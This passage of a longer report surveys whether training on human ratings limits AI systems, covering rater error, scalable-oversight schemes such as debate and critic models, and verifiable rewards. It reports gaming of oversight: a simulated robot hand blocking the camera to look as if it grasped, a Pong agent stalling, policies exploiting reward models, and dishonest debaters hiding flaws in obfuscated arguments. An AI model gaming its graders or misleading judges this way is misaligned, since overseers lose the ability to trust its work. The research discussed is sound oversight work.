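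A commenter replied that a customer does not have to judge every possible program. If it is unclear whether a program will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Another commenter gave an example of how a producer can make judging easier. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard for anyone else to confirm that the result is a product of exactly two primes unless the producer supplies them.

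Leike would treat unexplained answers the same way. If a model writes code that depends on a number being prime but cannot give any evidence that the number is prime, people should throw the code away. This is safe, but it may mean losing code that was correct.

Many answers have no short proof that a producer could supply. When a chatbot recommends a dose of a medicine, the evidence that the dose is right comes from clinical trials, not from the answer. Leike discusses a harder case, in which an AI designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but cannot explain the prediction. People would have to test the drug on volunteers, and even a trial could miss side effects that take many years to appear.

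Claims that something is absent are also hard to judge. One working attack proves that a program is insecure, but no single observation can prove it secure, because that requires ruling out everything an attacker might try. Some programs have mathematical proofs of security, but somebody first has to state exactly what the program should do. A comment under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that this is often as much work as writing the program.

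Sometimes even the outcome gives a manager little basis for rating individual workers. The same comment describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each worker independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the product fails about 63% of the time. For a manager who sees only the finished product, a failure raises the probability that any particular worker made a mistake from 1% to only about 1.6%.

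### What averaging can fix

Raters who can recognise good work still slip sometimes, but random slips average out quickly. Suppose that each rater is right 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of 11 is right when at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11, which is about 0.92

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 11. A large enough panel is almost never wrong.

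Suppose instead that raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items and only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those items contain a tempting mistake. A single rater is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7), but the accuracy of a majority vote is quite different.

| Raters voting | Majority right, if each rater is right 70% of the time on every item | Majority right, if some items are misleading | Majority right on the misleading items alone |
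|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% | 8% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | under 0.1% |

A very large panel's accuracy levels off at 80% because the panel is wrong on every misleading item. A panel of 11 does slightly better because it occasionally gets a misleading item right by luck. The votes don't show which items are misleading, since an item on which about 70% of raters back the wrong answer looks the same as an ordinary item on which 70% back the right one. Telling the two apart requires a withheld answer key or some other outside source of truth. Averaging therefore answers the ceiling claim only to the extent that raters' mistakes are independent, which is an empirical question.

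In practice, developers rarely ask 11 people about the same answer. A reward model does much of the averaging, because it fits many ratings of similar answers at once. In the 2017 experiments, the reward model allowed for a 10% chance that a rater chose at random, which is the harmless kind of error, so it never predicted a preference with more than 95% confidence.

If errors are random, training can make a policy more accurate than the verdicts it learns from. Suppose a policy answers correctly 10% of the time, and a rater approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so 90% of the verdicts are right. Developers discard the rejected answers and train the policy to reproduce the mix that remains. Out of 100 answers, the rater approves 9 of the 10 correct ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so the policy's accuracy rises to 50%. A second round raises it to 90%, and a third to almost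 99%, which exceeds the rater's 90%.

This depends on the rater's mistakes being independent from one round to the next. If the rater accepts the same wrong answers every time, they all pass the second round, and the policy stays at 50% however long training continues.

### Judging work in an unfamiliar field

Wentworth's other main objection is that people often cannot recognise good work in a field they do not know. In *What Money Cannot Buy* he contrasts two families threatened by smallpox in 1774. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, knew that people who had caught cowpox did not seem to get smallpox, so he infected his wife and children with cowpox. They stayed healthy through later outbreaks. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that May. He could have offered a fortune for a way to protect himself, but he could not have told Jesty from the many quacks who would also have come forward.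 His own doctors would probably have warned him against Jesty.

Wentworth thinks the same applies to everyday purchases. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the keyboard, he would usually find a flaw that mattered to him and that he had missed when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers do not see.

A defender can reply that the argument claims only that judging is easier than producing. The king could not have picked out Jesty, but he was even less likely to discover vaccination himself, and few people who own a disappointing refrigerator could build a better one. Wentworth partly agrees, writing that it is often easier to tell which of several supposed experts is right than to work everything out from first principles. He also recommends running trials. A trial might have shown that Jesty was right,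 but a rater with a few minutes per answer cannot run one.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. RLHF depends on raters being right more often than wrong, whether or not judging is easier than producing. A task can be much easier to judge than to do and still be too hard for its raters. If the king had known nothing, more advice would not have harmed him. But a larger panel of doctors who consistently favoured the wrong treatments would have made things worse, as a larger panel does on the misleading items in the table.

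The refrigerator example supports a milder conclusion. Buyers' choices have led manufacturers to make refrigerators that almost none of those buyers could design, but those choices have improved only the qualities that buyers notice. A reward based on ratings would improve a model in the same uneven way.

Critics also point out that Leike's everyday examples mostly involve people who are not trying to fool the judge. In the discussion of Wentworth's post on verification, one commenter notes that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. The commenter on the other side thinks a decent chance of catching mistakes is enough to delegate work to AI. He adds that a security hole may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody else has pointed it out.

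Checking can take too much work even for a fully competent judge. LWN reported that in January 2026 the software project curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because it was receiving too many worthless ones, many of them written with AI. AI had made plausible reports very easy to produce, but somebody still had to read them.

Leike has become more guarded about the hardest cases. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that people could still read and understand what models produce, but that researchers had made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), define fuzzy tasks as those that lack clear criteria and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. They argue that AI safety research contains many such tasks, which is a problem for Leike's plan to have AI produce that research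 while people evaluate it.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

The work announced in 2017 also included a case where human feedback failed even though the subject matter was simple. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people rated what they saw through a camera. The policy learned to hold the hand in front of the object, where it blocked the camera's view and looked as if it had a grip.

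Telling whether a hand is holding a ball takes no special expertise, but the raters could not see the gap between the hand and the ball. More raters would have made the same mistake because they would all have watched through the same camera. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge, but they could do this only because they had found out that the hand was not grasping anything.

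With the lines in place, judging a grasp was again easier than performing one. The robot hand is a limiting case of the argument because judging loses its advantage entirely when the picture leaves out the one fact the judge needs. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar in today's language models. It attributes much of their misbehaviour to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, which can reward a model for seeming to succeed.

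### When the argument defeats the ceiling claim

The ceiling claim is false if it means that a model cannot learn to do what its raters cannot do, or that it cannot be right more often than a single rater. Training on raters' judgments can produce such a model only if four conditions hold.

1. Raters can see what makes an output good, either in the output itself or in a proof or test result that comes with it. The backflip met this condition and the robot hand did not.
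2. On each type of item, raters prefer the better output more often than not. A good average is not enough, because it can hide a group of items on which most raters are wrong.
3. The policy sometimes produces better outputs for raters to choose. In Enduro it helped that contractors could reward partial progress.
4. Raters remain reliable as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and the rallies went on and on.

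Even when all four hold, premise 3 of the circularity objection still limits what ratings can teach, unless the model's skill carries over to items raters cannot judge, as it did in the invented example of the long computer programs.

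## The case for giving human judges AI help

A model can learn from ratings only about differences that raters can see, but AI help may let raters see more. Suppose raters can judge short computer programs but not long ones. A model trained on their ratings learns to find bugs, and with its help they can judge somewhat longer programs. Their new ratings then train a better bug-finder. The training signal still comes from human judgement, but that judgement improves with each round, so training is not limited to what raters could judge at the start. Researchers call the general aim scalable oversight, which means supervision that stays reliable after models become more capable than the people supervising them.

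Four schemes for giving human judges AI help appeared between 2018 and 2022. They differ in what the AI does for the judge and how much the judge still decides.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a five-step procedure for training a model on answers that a person produces with the model's own help.

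1. A person takes a hard question and writes down easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that final answer directly.
5. The person starts again with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it handles simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too.

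A person uses their own judgement to choose the subquestions and weigh the answers. In one example, a person compares two designs for a public transport system. Copies of the model estimate the costs, the likely number of passengers and the risks, but the person decides how much each should count, with no outside standard for what makes a design good.

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five puzzles with computable answers. In one, a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items, and the model must say where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find its place after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 8, and then where an item in that position goes after 8 more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.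 But a hand-written program stood in for the person and always split the questions sensibly, so the experiment does not show that people can do the same with real questions.

The test was also favorable because the simplest facts, such as where one shuffle sends an item, were always right. If each were right only 99% of the time, with independent errors, a chain of 64 shuffles would be right about 53% of the time (0.99^64).

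### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike and others proposed a scheme closer to ordinary RLHF in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Developers train a first model on a task that people can judge unaided. That model then helps people judge a second model's work on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Rating whole novels would take people far too long, so AI helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and people can train the helpers by rating their work.

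A person still gives the final rating and decides which aspects of the novel to assess. If nobody assesses some aspect, training may push it in any direction. The person's share of the work also shrinks as the chain of models grows longer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether small mistakes by one model cause larger ones in the next. If developers could keep the errors bounded, each model's reliability would follow from that of the model before, as in a proof by induction.

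### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems train by playing it many times.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge did not have to think of the passport problem or its solution.

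Irving and colleagues rest the scheme on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with an analogy to complexity theory in which a fast program H replaces the judge. For a question q, checking a single answer x with H covers the class NP, the problems whose solutions come with a short certificate. Debate asks for something more elaborate:

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts

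Alice chooses the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones. With enough turns, this exchange can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can do this. There are 78,498 primes below one million. If Alice says there are 78,500, Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one and repeats the question for that half. After 20 halvings, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

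In a debate, human judgement enters through the judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might stick to what they already believed. An argument can also depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The researchers hoped that voting, training or better instructions would make judges good enough.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with an AI judge and pictures of handwritten digits. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one honest and one lying debater, who both saw the whole picture, each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one digit in advance. Neither debater could lie about the pixels.

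### AI feedback guided by written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, went further and replaced human raters with a model, but only for judging whether a response is harmful. In the first of two training stages, a model already trained to be helpful answers prompts that invite harmful replies. It criticises its own answer using a written principle and rewrites it, usually several times with different principles. Developers then train a model to imitate the final versions.

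In the second stage, this model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. Those choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as in RLHF.

People wrote the principles, only about ten in all, and Bai and colleagues admit choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way. Human ratings also trained the initial helpful model and supplied all the reward model's helpfulness data. Crowdworkers then compared the finished models.

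The method did correct one mistake in the earlier ratings. Raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and models had learned to dodge such prompts. Bai and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they could use the new method to train a model that explains its objections. A written principle offers much less protection against a mistake that its authors share with the raters.

### Sandwiching

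Researchers can test these schemes only on questions that somebody can answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people work with the model and get no expert help, and researchers then check their results with an expert or a withheld answer key.

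Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from specialised exams and the other about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to read each story and answer questions about it. The model was an ordinary chat assistant, so the experiment tested the simplest possible form of help.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
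| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined by a weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did without it, so they did not just copy its answers. Some asked about each option separately and cleared the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations, which they could look up.

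The experiment's conditions were favorable, though. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible in real use. Each group had only four people, because Bowman and colleagues dropped the best unaided performer from each. Help also made people overconfident about the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, a little above their accuracy, and votes with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time.

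### When the judge cannot see the text

The assistant in that experiment made mistakes but was not trying to mislead anyone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between models told to defend a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story, but software checked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

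One study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. AI judges did worse in all three conditions, at 48%, 54% and 76%.

When judges erred after a debate, the debater with the right answer had usually argued badly, often by choosing weak quotations. When judges erred with a single adviser, they had usually failed to get the important quotations out of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where the adviser caused many human errors by obscuring the evidence.

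*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that, in earlier experiments with human judges, a 2022 study found no gain from debate and a 2023 study found one. The 2023 team credited longer debates, a bigger gap in knowledge and the judge's freedom to ask questions. Khan and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the last explanation, because their judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions.

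The verified quotations were probably essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that debate can bring hidden facts to a judge who is able to trust those facts. It does not show whether debate also helps a judge who has all the facts but reasons less well.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. It also beat judging without help when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers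 had trained the judges to answer questions rather than assess debates.

### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments again used human judges, this time on subjects about which they already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims before and after help from AI systems that had reference sources to cite.

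In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical subjects. The debaters had no special access to the answers, so any advantage over the judges came from their general abilities, including persuasion as well as knowledge. Across five experiments with 507 people, about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the accuracy of judges without help for Khan and colleagues, and the judges' accuracy before help for the other two studies.

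| Study | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 60% to 78% | 60% to 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar technology | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

Debate helped in all three, while a single adviser helped only when the judge could not see the story. The latest gain looks larger than it is because judges in Carro and colleagues' debate group happened to start ten points behind those with one adviser. They finished about nine points ahead, but were still right only 57.6% of the time on questions where chance would give 50%. A vote weighted by confidence did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

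The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters because developers would like to leave most of the judging to AI to reduce costs.

### Critiques of code

Developers can also add AI help to their existing rating process. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. This is roughly the first step of recursive reward modelling.

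Ratings of critiques could have had the same weakness as ratings of code, because a contractor who misses a bug also can't tell that a critique has missed it. McAleese and colleagues avoided this by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into working answers and describe what they had done. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. Since they already knew about at least one bug, they could check whether each critique had caught it.

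CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On mistakes that ChatGPT made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and they substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor disagreed that strongly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group. A persuasive critique could also have led contractors to lower some ratings that deserved to stay high.

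CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, far more often than people did. Contractors working with it made fewer false reports than the model alone but more than people working without it. Nobody knew which balance between catching bugs and avoiding false reports would produce the best ratings. Testing this would have meant collecting separate ratings at each balance and training a model on each set, which McAleese and colleagues judged too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and noted that the assumption would fail if critics introduced consistent biases.

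### A helper trained by the people it corrects

Critics can object that these schemes only move the circularity back a step. The helper also learned from human ratings, so it may have learned the mistakes it is supposed to correct. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly warns that hidden biases could make an AI overseer unreliable.

Suppose again that every rater believes every fourth year is a leap year. They will approve of critiques that call correct handling of the year 2100 a bug. A critic trained on their approval will report correct programs as faulty, and the raters will become more certain of their belief. But if the critic sometimes quotes the calendar rule and links to an official source, the raters can discover their mistake, even though they trained the critic.

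A helper does not have to be trustworthy for its help to be useful, provided that people can check what it gives them. For example, they can check whether a quotation appears in the story or whether a reported bug makes the program fail. This does not apply to helpers that give people only a conclusion and a confident explanation. Kenton and colleagues let a single adviser choose which answer to defend, as a chatbot normally does. The judges were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training on their verdicts would have rewarded the adviser for its mistakes. In the matching version of debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they did slightly worse when the choice was right.

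Inserted bugs are another way to break the circle, because they give the critic mistakes that somebody already knows about. But they may not resemble mistakes that nobody has noticed, and McAleese and colleagues say that inserted bugs differ considerably from natural ones.

Using each model to help judges supervise a stronger one also requires every step to work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Assisted judges might therefore be able to supervise a model slightly stronger than their helper but fail with one that is much stronger.

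### Flaws that neither side can find

A more specific problem with debate is that the honest debater may need an enormous amount of computing. In the prime-counting example, Bob could refute Alice because he knew the true count in each half of the range, but those counts are hard to compute for very large numbers. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) observe that the original scheme assumed the honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

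There is still the possibility that a liar makes an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. As an example, take a number that is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Alice claims that it has no divisors except 1 and itself. Bob runs a quick test and learns that it does have others, but the test does not reveal them. Alice now splits the possible smaller divisors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. One of these statements is false, and Bob can't tell which. Alice doesn't know either, and she doesn't need to. To corner her by guessing, Bob would have to choose the correct half about 1,000 times in a row. (Here he could simply show the judge his test, but many true beliefs do not come with one.)

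Alice gives the judge a detailed argument, and Bob insists that it must be wrong somewhere. If the judge sides with Alice, training rewards obfuscation. If the judge sides with Bob, debaters can defeat any long, correct argument by claiming that it contains a flaw they cannot find.

One reply is prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol that Carro and colleagues list among the attempts to mitigate the problem. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how probable each one is. Alice then has to pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and dispute it. If she splits the possible divisors into 1,000 equal ranges, Bob can give each range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. Alice can't show that any estimate is too high, because she doesn't know where the divisor is.

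This makes things harder for honest provers. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 steps, all correct and all necessary. An estimator who gives each step a 99.9% probability can say that the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Yet each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for Alice to attack. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions still hold despite small errors in the estimates. It is unclear how many important arguments meet this condition.

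### Whether AI judges make the same mistakes

Developers who cannot find enough good human judges might use a panel of AI models and trust its judgment when the models agree. As with human raters, this works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the writing of 32 language models on 100 tasks. The three AI judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99. They agreed less on the scores for individual pieces of writing, which a training procedure would use. The average correlation there was 0.72.

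One task asked for a pitch to investors from an education company in China. The AI judges all gave a polished answer more than 9 points out of 10 because none of them considered that China had banned the company's business model, for-profit school tutoring, in 2021. Song and colleagues then told the judges to write down relevant facts before scoring. Claude's score fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT's fell to 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

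This procedure also lowered agreement in a larger test on two models' writing. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had been relying on the same surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone. Agreement rose on educational and academic tasks, where professional standards exist, which would be hard to explain if the extra instructions had only made the scores noisier. The judges also agreed much less when each wrote its own scoring guide. Giving them the same headings, with no other content, restored 62% of the total agreement.

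Across the 32 models, agreement tended to fall as the quality of the writing rose, with a rank correlation of −0.513. If this holds generally, AI feedback becomes less reliable when developers most need it, to choose between two good answers. But two of the five models with the lowest agreement were raw base models with low scores. Song and colleagues also measured quality by the same judges' average scores, so any mistakes the judges shared would have affected that measure too. And correlations tend to shrink when scores are close together, as they may be for strong models.

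Disagreement doesn't prove that judges are independent either, and researchers need correct answers to count the mistakes judges share. Carro and colleagues had correct answers when they tested panels of AI judges, some of which they had instructed to hold false beliefs. In panels of seven different judges, discussion after a debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance. Judges in the minority on these single-model panels were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, while those on the mixed panels were more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference to accuracy.

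### Telling information from persuasion

An AI helper can change people's minds without improving their judgement. One way to check is to have it argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and count how many people it moves toward each. If it only persuades, it should move people toward the wrong answer as often as toward the right one.

The single advisers in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did somewhat better than that. When the adviser was right and the judge had started out wrong, 75% of judges switched to the right answer. When the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right, 51% switched to the wrong one. Some of the difference may reflect what the judges already knew. But among judges whose adviser disagreed with them, more had started out right than wrong, so their overall accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% even though the advisers were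 more convincing when they were right.

Another test is to make the helper more persuasive and measure the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues tried this with AI judges, generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win approval. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. In this setting, competition seems to have made rewarding persuasion bring out information, at least when verified quotations were available.

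None of these experiments trained a new model on the assisted human ratings, a step the spiral requires. The most convincing test would train three otherwise identical models, one on ratings from unaided people, one on ratings from people with AI help, and one on the helper's ratings alone. Researchers would then compare the models' answers with a withheld key on questions that unaided raters usually get wrong. If the model trained on assisted ratings gave the most correct answers, and kept its lead as the helper became more persuasive, the help would be adding information that neither the people nor the helper could supply alone. If raters became more confident and approved more answers while correctness stayed the same, the help would only be persuading them.

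## The case for replacing human judgement with automatic checks

A judge with AI help can still come to believe something false. Developers can instead base the reward on facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a chess position is checkmate or whether a program crashes. A reward that comes from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

### Learning from consequences

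Silver and Sutton expect expert ratings to put a ceiling on an agent's performance because experts usually judge advice or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it, so a strategy that is better than they realise gets a low reward. Silver and Sutton would instead base rewards on what happens afterwards, and they call such rewards "grounded". An agent that searches for stronger materials could learn from measured tensile strength, and a tutoring agent from its students' exam results. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

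They also argue from history. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned in Newton's terms. People got past each of these views by making predictions and observing what happened. An agent that learned only from experts' opinions could not have done the same.

Games are the main precedent for replacing human judgement with automatic checks. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, the rules determine who won, and training makes the winner's moves more likely. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games remain a useful test. Reinforcement learning programs used self-play to equal or surpass people at backgammon, chess, Go and poker, and AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

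Game results can also reveal differences that players may miss. Suppose one opening move wins 52% of games between equal players and another wins 50%. Club players would probably call the moves equally good. But over 10,000 games with each move, chance typically shifts the difference by only about 0.7 percentage points, so a two-point gap would usually stand out.

Silver and Sutton concede that these methods did not carry over from simulations to open-ended real problems, which rarely have a single, precisely defined reward. Mathematics and programming are closer to games because their rewards are easier to define, and much of the recent progress has been in these two fields.

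### Rewarding the answers that pass

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training on verifiable rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The procedure has four steps.

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each one. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with a stored one, and for a programming problem it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
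4. The procedure starts again with new questions.

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. The strength of the push on answer i depends on its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In a simplified example that omits DeepSeek's second reward for correct formatting, a passing answer earns 1 and a failing answer earns 0. If 4 of the 16 answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage rises to about 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

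If all 16 answers in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question. When the policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time, about 15% of groups contain at least one correct answer, and at 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups do. Automatic checks remove the need for a competent rater, but the policy must still sometimes produce a good answer by itself.

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, without the usual stage of imitating human answers. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. No person rated any of them. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. Some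 researchers go further and reward a model for answers that agree with its other answers, which requires no answer key.

The model also learned to write longer chains of reasoning, check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer and its format. A bad argument that happens to reach the right number therefore gets the same reward as a good one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare, but a guess on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time.

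DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit them during long training runs. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce the finished model, R1, the company added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, although this reward slightly reduced performance. It also added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and the safety model learned from 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

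DeepSeek's final stage of training lasted 1,700 steps, and it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. DeepSeek used automatic checks for correctness but still relied on learned judgements of helpfulness and safety.

### Proofs that nobody had understood

Formal mathematics allows a stricter check than comparison with a stored answer. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs, and it won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

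By 2026 such systems were solving research problems. In May, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Lean has checked a version of this proof and of some of the others. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has far-reaching consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.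 The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The day after OpenAI's release, people had understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She and her colleagues could not have rated it, at least at first. If they had compared the proof with a subtly broken one, their preferences would have depended largely on presentation, and this proof was badly written.

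Lean could check the proof anyway. The 2026 results do not show exactly how developers trained the models, but they do show that a check can be reliable on answers that the best available experts cannot yet judge. A reward from such a check therefore remains informative even when humans do not understand the answer.

### What a proof checker certifies

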